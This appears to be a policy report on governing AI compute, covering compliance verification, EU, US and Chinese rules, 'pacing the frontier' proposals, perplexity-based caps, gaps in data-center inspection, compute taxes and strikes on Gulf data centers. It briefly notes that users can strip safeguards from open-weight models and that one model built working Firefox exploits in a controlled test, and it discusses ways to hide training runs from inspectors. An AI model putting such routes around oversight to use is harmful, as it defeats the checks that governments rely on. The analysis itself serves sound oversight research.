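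Wasil and colleagues (2024) listed ten methods for checking compliance with an international agreement and grouped them by how much cooperation they need. Satellites, customs data and informants need almost no cooperation, while inspections need the host country's consent and location checks need special rules for chips. Baker and colleagues (2025) described six largely independent approaches, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. They proposed running several at once, so that a country would have to defeat all of them to cheat. Much of this hardware still needs research. Model weights may be worth more than the building that houses them, so owners would also have to be confident that the hardware wouldn't leak them.

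No country has agreed to international inspections of its AI data centers. The closest existing arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside an AI company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Such an assessment can find things that an inspector in a server hall could not. In November, for example, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

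### What the law covers now

Nearly all AI laws apply to models and companies, not to buildings.

| Rule | Applies to | Threshold | Does it reach the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models on the EU market, wherever developers trained them | 10^25 operations | No |
| EU energy reporting | Data centers | 500 kilowatts | Yes, for energy and water |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
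| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Frontier models, voluntarily | Advanced cyber capabilities | No |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Services for the public | None based on computing | No |

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk." Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and record how much computing and energy its training used. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that wants European customers can't avoid these rules by moving a training run from Germany to Texas.

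California requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, so the law covers unreleased models too. New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois legislators have passed SB 315, a bill on outside audits.

Federal policy is looser on paper. Trump's June order set up a voluntary arrangement in which the government can examine a model for up to 30 days and test it against classified benchmarks, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump postponed signing it after industry objections. The final order expressly does not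 create a power to license models (Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

In practice, the government may already have a say in whether a model is released. Hashim and colleagues write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

On September 29 the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed an accord with Trump. They committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise. The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House has since given developers until December 31 to hire the outside auditors. The four layers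 cover the companies and their models but not their data centers.

China registers AI services, not training runs. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Beijing also gives orders about data centers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centers less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on projects further along case by case. Few other governments could give such orders so easily.

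### Proposals to slow AI down

In 2026 people began asking whether governments could enforce a slower pace of AI development. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI supported the statement. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that without early groundwork, governments and companies would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

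Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed embedded evaluators, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

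The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected in September to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic's choice of a shorter wait than Amodei recommended somewhat supports that objection, although Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen it.

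A waiting period is also nearly impossible to check at a data center. The same chips run the new model whether it is answering a customer or writing code for its successor. An evaluator would need to read the company's internal logs to tell the difference.

A limit on computing would be much easier to check at a data center. A December discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, set limits on how fast capabilities grow "or on inputs to the development of frontier models." Officials can count compute more easily than any other input. If CAISI capped a run at 10^27 operations, for example, a developer would need the whole Abilene campus for almost four months to reach the cap, which would be hard to do unnoticed.

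Two other bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models, but would rely on private auditors for testing. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three but criticize the 18-month wait before most of its measures come into force. The largest campuses may be several times bigger by then.

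None of the three would override stricter state laws. A Senate draft from September would have overridden them in exchange for federal power to block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to base limits on how capable models are instead of how much computing went into them. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, after pretraining. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*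 (2026) reported that OpenAI's loss on its own private code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which its models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on a perplexity level and not go below it until they could monitor their models well enough.

Perplexity captures efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of each chip.

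Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and listed drawbacks of using loss as a measure (Kaplan, 2026). Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. If companies capped only pretraining, Kaplan expects they would do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one is not equivalent to 0.8 at another.

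Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much a cap would leave uncontrolled. It covers reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose 52 percent as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. On that basis, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result carries over to the leading companies, which would put far more effort into later training under a cap.

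The bigger difficulty for a government is that nobody can measure perplexity from outside, because an official would need the model and a shared set of test text that no developer had trained on. Reinforcement learning uses chips, and California's law counts it toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. A limit on total computing would therefore cover the stage that Kaplan worries about, and inspectors could check part of that computing at the data center. The limit would still miss the efficiency gains that perplexity reflects.

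## What would oversight based on data centers miss?

Inspecting large data centers works as oversight only while the AI activity that matters happens inside them, and some of it already happens elsewhere. People can copy a finished model, train an equally able one with less computing, spread the training over many places, or improve a model without another large training run. Some computing also takes place in large buildings that inspectors can't enter.

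### Copies of the weights

Closing a data center doesn't eliminate a dangerous model already trained there, because copies can be kept and run elsewhere. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterward. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. The weights of the best models that anyone can download total about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable hard drive. Developers also make many copies during training, because they spread the weights over many chips and save them at intervals. Barnett says that proving a developer has deleted every copy is an unsolved problem.

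Much of the copying is legal, because some developers publish their models' weights. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove the safeguards from these open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* says that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, by a few months. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks models can complete. On December 3, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 93 days earlier. The best American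 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for hacking, at six to seven months. All these figures count from a closed model's public release, and companies may have had equally good private models earlier.

Even models that trail the leading ones can do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. An inspector at a data center would not notice $1,000 worth of computing.

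### Less computing for the same ability

Better methods and better data reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability, but estimates of the yearly fall vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the requirement halves every six to eight months, or falls about three- to fourfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the fall might be 60-fold, the highest of these estimates. Researchers have little reliable data, because companies often don't disclose how much computing they used and developers can train models to do well on the tests used to measure ability.

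Training a model that takes 10^26 operations today requires about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, drawing 26 megawatts for 90 days. The table shows how much power a 90-day run on the same type of chip would need to match that model in later years.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 26 MW | 13 MW | 6 MW | 3 MW |
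| 3 times | 26 MW | 9 MW | 3 MW | 1 MW |
| 10 times | 26 MW | 2.6 MW | 260 kW | 26 kW |

The last figure is 13 chips, which is less than a fifth of a rack.

The table may exaggerate how quickly small clusters catch up, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In an invented example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two such improvements could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. Ho points out that the paper's experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the runs it draws conclusions about. Ho also thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, which would probably help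 small runs too.

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with no more than 10^26 operations, including later-stage training, and many with considerably less, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Those models are at or below the level where California's and New York's laws begin to apply. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already. Another user replied that the statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more. But the racks for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would cost about $540 million, so few groups could afford one today.

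### Training in many places

Large companies may split a training run across sites because they can't get enough power in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run across linked sites with a combined ten gigawatts of power, which could do 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days. In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced a system that trains one model across data centers using only internet-level bandwidth. Sites of this size are easy to find, but to measure the run, a government would have to add up the computation at all of them, and some might be abroad.

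Networks of strangers are harder to oversee. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join or leave during the run. Chips in an ordinary run exchange results after every step, but here each participant trained alone for 30 steps and then sent the others a summary of the changes, compressed more than 146-fold.

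Training operations are usually estimated as 6 × weights × pieces of text. By that formula, Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights and 1.1 trillion pieces of text, took about 5 × 10^23 operations. Lidin and colleagues know of no larger finished run of this kind. The largest known run of any kind, xAI's Grok 4, took about a thousand times as many, or 5 × 10^26 by Epoch AI's estimate. The startup Macrocosmos has reported an early run of a model with 100 billion weights, at about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data center (Cruz, in *Orion-100B*).

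Training runs over the internet have been growing about 20-fold a year and the largest runs fivefold. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but concludes that the networks are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. Internet runs could still pass existing legal thresholds. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, was once fast enough to do 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold, without a large data center.

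Small networks haven't yet gained much from the fall in computing needs. Covenant-72B scores about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in 2023 and took about 8 × 10^23 operations by the same formula. If computing needs had fallen threefold every year, Covenant-72B should have needed less than a tenth as many operations, but it needed more than half as many. Training over the internet wastes some computing, and Covenant-72B's developers may have had worse data and methods than the leading companies.

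### Improving a model without a large run

Companies increasingly improve their models after the main training run. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as large an improvement on some tests as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They use more compute for each answer, so what a model can do depends partly on how long its user lets it run. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only when run with a great deal of compute, only large clusters could run it that way, and inspectors might already be watching those.

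Later-stage training is also easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into producing many attempts at a problem, which separate machines can do with little communication. The INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 machines over the internet.

A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the original's abilities for 3 percent of the computing. Collecting the stronger model's answers can look like ordinary customer traffic at the data center that runs it.

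### Sites that inspectors can't enter

American inspections alone would miss more than a quarter of the AI compute acquired since 2022. Outsiders also don't know where most of the world's chips are. Epoch AI's list of data centers covered 5.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, out of 20.2 million that chip makers had sold, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. The list focuses on the largest sites, so most of the remaining compute is probably in smaller ones. Governments could trace much of it through sales records.

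Smuggled chips have no such records. If someone gathered 10,000 of the roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers have brought into China, they could do 10^26 operations in nine or ten months. Barnett points out that the absolute number of untracked chips matters even if most of the world's supply is easy to track. If one percent of the 20.2 million were untracked, that would be about 200,000.

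Governments may also hide chips of their own. Barnett expects some would refuse to open military data centers to foreign inspectors, and some might stockpile chips if they saw a ban coming. A country with no hidden chips would still have trouble proving it. But rivals can accept intrusive inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their nuclear sites under the START treaties.

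### How much time would oversight gain?

Supporters of site-based oversight can reply that it only has to catch the first model with a dangerous ability. The first developer to get there normally uses a great deal of computing, and others follow later with less. Suppose the first model takes *M* operations, inspectors watch every cluster that could do *N* operations in 90 days, and the requirement falls by a factor *e* each year. The time until someone could match the model unobserved is

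log(*M* / *N*) / log(*e*) years.

If *M* is 10^26 and *N* is 10^25, the time is one year when *e* is 10 and about two years when *e* is 3. Monitoring clusters a tenth as large would double the time, but inspectors would then have to visit any building with two of Nvidia's current racks.

This assumes that every country with large sites takes part and that nobody leaks or publishes the weights. If only the United States took part, the delay might last only until Chinese developers published an equivalent model, which now takes them three to seven months. Even that could give software makers time to find and fix flaws with the strongest closed models before attackers had anything as good, though the Firefox test shows that they would also have to deliver the fixes quickly.

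The first developer may not need the largest clusters for much longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could do 10^26 operations in about two days. Companies also use their largest sites for experiments and for serving customers, so a frontier run can take up a small part of one. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues for the strongest models, their developers will still need large sites, but Anthropic's figures suggest that most new models no longer follow the trend.

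Another reply is that using AI widely takes many chips even if training it doesn't. This holds for a service with millions of users or for replacing a large share of office workers. But Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold. On those figures, the computing power needed for the same amount of AI work falls to a little over half each year. The reply also doesn't hold for a harm that one person can do with one copy of a model.

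The power draw of the largest campuses is also hard to hide. But the 26 megawatts in the table is no more than an ordinary data center uses. If that figure falls by a factor of three each year, it will be about 3 megawatts in two years, too little for satellites to single out.

### Rules on companies, models and staff

Rules on companies can apply wherever the work happens. A developer required to report its models' abilities, serious incidents and stock of chips, as Barnett recommends, would have to include work it spread over five countries or did on rented machines. Reports on abilities also cover gains from distillation and later-stage training, which a count of operations can miss. The EU and California already require some of this reporting, but a company can leave things out.

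Rules on models can require tests before a company sells a model or publishes its weights, and can set security standards against theft. Only these rules address open weights, because Amazon could train Ergo at a fully inspected site and still let anyone download it. They have to apply before publication because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

Rules on staff can uncover what a company or government hides. Barnett recommends protecting whistleblowers and suggests interviewing researchers regularly. Few people can advance the most capable models, so a secret program would have trouble hiring them unnoticed. These measures would work less well if researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate, and much less well if AI systems did the research.

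These rules do little about someone who has already downloaded a dangerous model. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains one, partly because there will be no clear sign when it is too late. Barnett also proposes steering small buyers toward renting chips from cloud companies, which would keep more of the world's computing in large data centers where inspectors can find it.

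## Do taxation and oversight help or hinder each other?

Barnett wants AI developers to report how many chips they own. Virginia's counties already collect similar information, because owners declare every year what computer equipment they have, when they bought it and what it cost. A tax office and an AI regulator could share much of this paperwork. But the tax office loses money when compute leaves or stops growing, and a regulator may one day want to stop that growth.

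### What tax records would tell a regulator

A regulator with access to equipment tax returns could start with every company that declared at least $54 million of new equipment in a year, enough to buy the 18 racks that can reach the EU's compute threshold in three months. Many of these companies would be running ordinary servers, so the county collecting the tax would also have to ask for the type and number of chips. An electricity tax adds a record of each site's power use, which indicates how heavily its equipment is being used. Virginia's electricity tax also covers power that data centers generate themselves, which utility meters don't record.

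Owners have a reason to leave chips off a list that determines their tax bill. Loudoun County's tax on a $3 million rack comes to about $205,000 over the rack's life. But a profitable owner can deduct the rack from its federal taxable profit, which saves about $630,000 at the 21 percent rate. Hiding the rack from both governments would therefore cost more than it saved. To gain from hiding it, the owner would have to declare it to the federal government but not to the county, and the two could catch this by comparing records. This deterrent is weaker for developers that make no profit, and it won't stop anyone who wants to keep a training run secret badly enough to give up the deduction.

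Irwin and colleagues want regulators' tools to help enforce a tax. To reach companies that run open models on their own machines, they suggest an international register of advanced chips and hardware that can verify what a chip has been doing. They also want researchers to develop hidden marks in a model's output that identify the model. These marks would keep developers from billing for one model while running a cheaper one, and could help regulators find undeclared models. Much of this still depends on unsolved research, and token records would not cover training runs, which produce no sales.

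### Taxes that doubled as regulation

Governments have combined taxes and controls before, and they have also kept strict accounts without any tax.

| Case | What officials track | Tax? | Main difference from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| British spirits, 1823 to the 1980s | Everything a distillery made, often with an excise officer on site | Yes | Volume and strength told officers all they needed |
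| US machine guns, since 1934 | Each gun and its owner | Yes, $200 per transfer | Most owners are individuals or small dealers |
| US diesel, since the 1990s | Whether fuel contains the red dye that marks it as untaxed | Yes | A chip looks the same whatever it computes |
| EU cigarettes, since 2019 | Each pack's route from the factory to the last stop before the shop | Yes | There are billions of packs and only millions of AI chips |
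| Coal and steel in six European countries, from 1953 | Companies' output and investment plans | Yes, up to 1 percent | The six governments had already agreed to share control |
| Nuclear material | The amount at each declared site | No | Nobody can copy uranium |

The machine gun tax is the closest precedent to a compute tax in purpose, because Congress wanted to control the guns and doubted that it could ban them outright. The European Coal and Steel Community is closest in form. Its founders wanted joint control over the materials of war, and the same body collected the levy and received the companies' reports. Nuclear accounting is the best model for checking the records, and it shows that a register can work without a tax.

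Physical checks can make a tax much harder to evade. The economists Justin Marion and Erich Muehlegger found that taxed diesel sales rose 26 percent after the US government began requiring untaxed fuel to be dyed, while sales of untaxed heating oil fell by a similar amount. Many truckers had evidently been buying heating oil to avoid the tax. Location checks on chips could similarly reduce evasion of an equipment tax.

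### Who may see the records

US law bars the Internal Revenue Service from passing tax information to other agencies unless Congress has allowed it. For alcohol, tobacco and firearms taxes, Congress lets federal officials see the records if their duties require it. Congress could write the same exception into a federal compute tax. Tax returns filed with Virginia counties fall under state confidentiality rules, so a federal AI regulator would need a separate agreement or a change in state law to see them.

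The machine gun register ran into another legal problem in 1968, when the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't punish a man for failing to register an illegal gun, because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress then rewrote the law to stop prosecutors from using a registration against the person who filed it. AI companies couldn't make the same argument, because American corporations have no right against self-incrimination. They could still argue that sharing their records would expose trade secrets. If a regulator leaked the records, companies would be less candid in later returns.

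### How a tax can weaken oversight

If a compute tax pushed data centers abroad, as ITIF expects, American inspectors would lose access to any site that moved. Rules on developers would be less affected, since they apply wherever a company trains its models.

The United States also keeps some influence over foreign sites that need American chips. The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for advanced US technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The United States could ask for inspections in a similar deal, but it would have less leverage if other countries' chips caught up with American ones.

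A tax on sales avoids most of this problem, but its records would contain little information about what happens at the site. A government that chose it would still need a separate register of chips.

An electricity tax encourages companies to use more efficient chips, which make a large training run cheaper and harder to spot from its power use. At current rates this effect is tiny. A run of 10^25 operations on Nvidia's current chips uses about 5.6 gigawatt-hours, so Virginia's tax on it would be about $61,000. The racks' capital cost over the three months of the run is more than $3 million. Halving the run's electricity use would save about $31,000 in tax, and the shortage of grid connections already gives companies a much stronger reason to buy efficient chips.

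### When officials need the money

Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service both collected royalties on offshore oil and regulated the safety of the rigs. It brought in about $13 billion a year. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded that April, killing 11 workers and causing a huge spill, a presidential commission found that the money had given the agency an incentive to promote drilling. The government then split the agency into separate offices for revenue and safety. An AI regulator could avoid this conflict by using the tax office's records without depending on the tax revenue.

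Separating tax collection from oversight helps less if the whole government depends on the revenue. Around 1910, taxes on alcohol supplied about 30 percent of US federal revenue. Congress introduced a permanent income tax in 1913, which made it affordable to ban alcohol a few years later. In the Depression, income tax receipts collapsed, and Congress legalized alcohol again in 1933. Donald Boudreaux and Adam Pritchard argue that revenue drove both the ban and its repeal, though changes in public opinion also mattered.

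Loudoun County already gets about 40 percent of its general fund from data centers, a far larger share than the federal government would. A national AI pause that stopped equipment purchases would quickly cut that income. Loudoun doesn't regulate AI models, but its officials, and those in every county with a similar budget, would have good reason to lobby against the pause.

### Does the oil comparison hold?

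Dependence on AI taxes would matter much more if AI replaced most paid work and governments got most of their revenue from those taxes. Some writers compare this to a rentier state, which gets most of its money from a source such as oil. In theory, a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them or educate them.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews the evidence that natural resources harm a country's politics and finds that petroleum is the only resource researchers have consistently linked to less democracy. It tends to keep authoritarian governments in power. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy after 1960. One analysis combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a robust negative effect on democracy. Another used improved data on government revenue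 from resources and found that this revenue strongly helped autocracies survive. Government revenue is the measure most relevant to a tax on AI.

Skeptics suggest that bad governments may pump more oil, which could explain the link without a resource curse. Ross replies that companies explore less and extract more slowly in undemocratic and violent countries, so reverse causation would make any resource curse look weaker than it is.

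Studies disagree about how oil affects existing democracies. Some find that it makes them more stable, some find no effect, and a third group suggests that it steadies rich democracies with strong institutions and weakens others. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it has remained one. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbors, but it counts Venezuela as a democracy, and Venezuela later became authoritarian.

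Oil money doesn't always lead governments to neglect their people. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which earned about as much per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute differences like this largely to whether rulers feared a revolt.

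Compute resembles oil in that a few companies control much of it, and this concentration seems to matter. Some studies have found that diamonds from deep mines prolong the rule of autocrats, while diamonds that people dig from riverbeds can shorten it, probably because a government can control a few mines more easily than thousands of diggers. Unlike an oil field, however, compute can move, because the companies that own most AI chips can put their next ones in another country. A government that relied on compute for revenue might therefore need its citizens less and have to please a handful of companies more.

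### Would citizens lose their influence?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the rentier argument to AI. They argue that governments serve people partly because of elections and partly because they need people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, elections may continue while officials have less and less reason to respond to voters, even if no AI system seizes power.

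If a government replaces lost wage taxes by taxing AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government for income, but the government no longer depends on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. Switching to a consumption tax doesn't solve the problem, because many people would be returning part of what the government had just paid them.

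Trammell and Patel think voters could keep control even after their work has lost its value. They argue that the power to cause destruction can stay widespread when the power that comes from being needed for production doesn't. They suggest that, just as people had to start going to the gym when physical work no longer kept them fit, a society might have to arrange deliberately for ordinary people to keep enough power to demand a say. They also expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage work.

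Much of the disagreement is about force. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to let governments predict and stop unrest, and to fill armies and police forces with machines that never refuse an order. If they are right, people will become less able to cause trouble when they most need to. Oversight adds to this problem, because one of its main aims is to prevent small groups from using AI to cause mass harm.

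The history of oil states can't show what happens to a government that needs nobody, because those states still need people to staff their armies and ministries. Spreading ownership of AI companies looks more promising than threats of destruction. Trammell and Patel favor redistributing capital itself partly because it spreads power as well as income. Shareholders with votes would have some influence that didn't depend on the government's goodwill.

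### Data centers as targets in war

Compute is easier to tax and inspect when it sits in a few large, known places, but it is also easier to attack. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran launched drones at American-owned data centers in the Gulf. Amazon told customers that drones "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and that another strike damaged one in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) partly blames the United States for also using Gulf data centers for its military.

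Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that one can take over when another fails. The strikes defeated that arrangement by knocking out two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Amazon later said that it couldn't recover data that customers had stored only in one of the zones. Most customers had by then resumed work in other regions, according to the notice reproduced in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. Although these were general cloud sites, not AI campuses, the outage shows how quickly computing work can move away from fixed buildings.

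In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)). In September the damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and OpenAI hadn't signed its lease at the UAE's planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

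The UAE is now likely to spread that campus over several sites, four people familiar with the plans told Reuters. Officials are also considering air defenses, underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, according to the Straits Times, which carried the story. The first gigawatt, a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE, is expected to stay where it is, with extra protection. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is proceeding as planned. Saudi Arabia is pressing ahead too. Its state-backed company Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centers and build more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

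Splitting a data center campus into several sites limits what one attack can destroy. By Epoch AI's cost figures, a 5-gigawatt campus would hold about $190 billion of buildings and equipment, while each of ten equal sites would hold $19 billion. But inspectors would have ten places to visit, and satellite images would show less of any site built underground. Electricity meters installed for a tax would then be more useful to a regulator, because a data center needs as much power below ground as above it.

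A register of data center sites could also give attackers a list of targets. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. It included a map supposedly showing the site's location, which wasn't public at the time. Governments could keep registers secret, but then voters couldn't check how much compute their officials were taxing or overseeing. Secrecy would also do little to protect the largest campuses, since anyone can buy satellite images of them.
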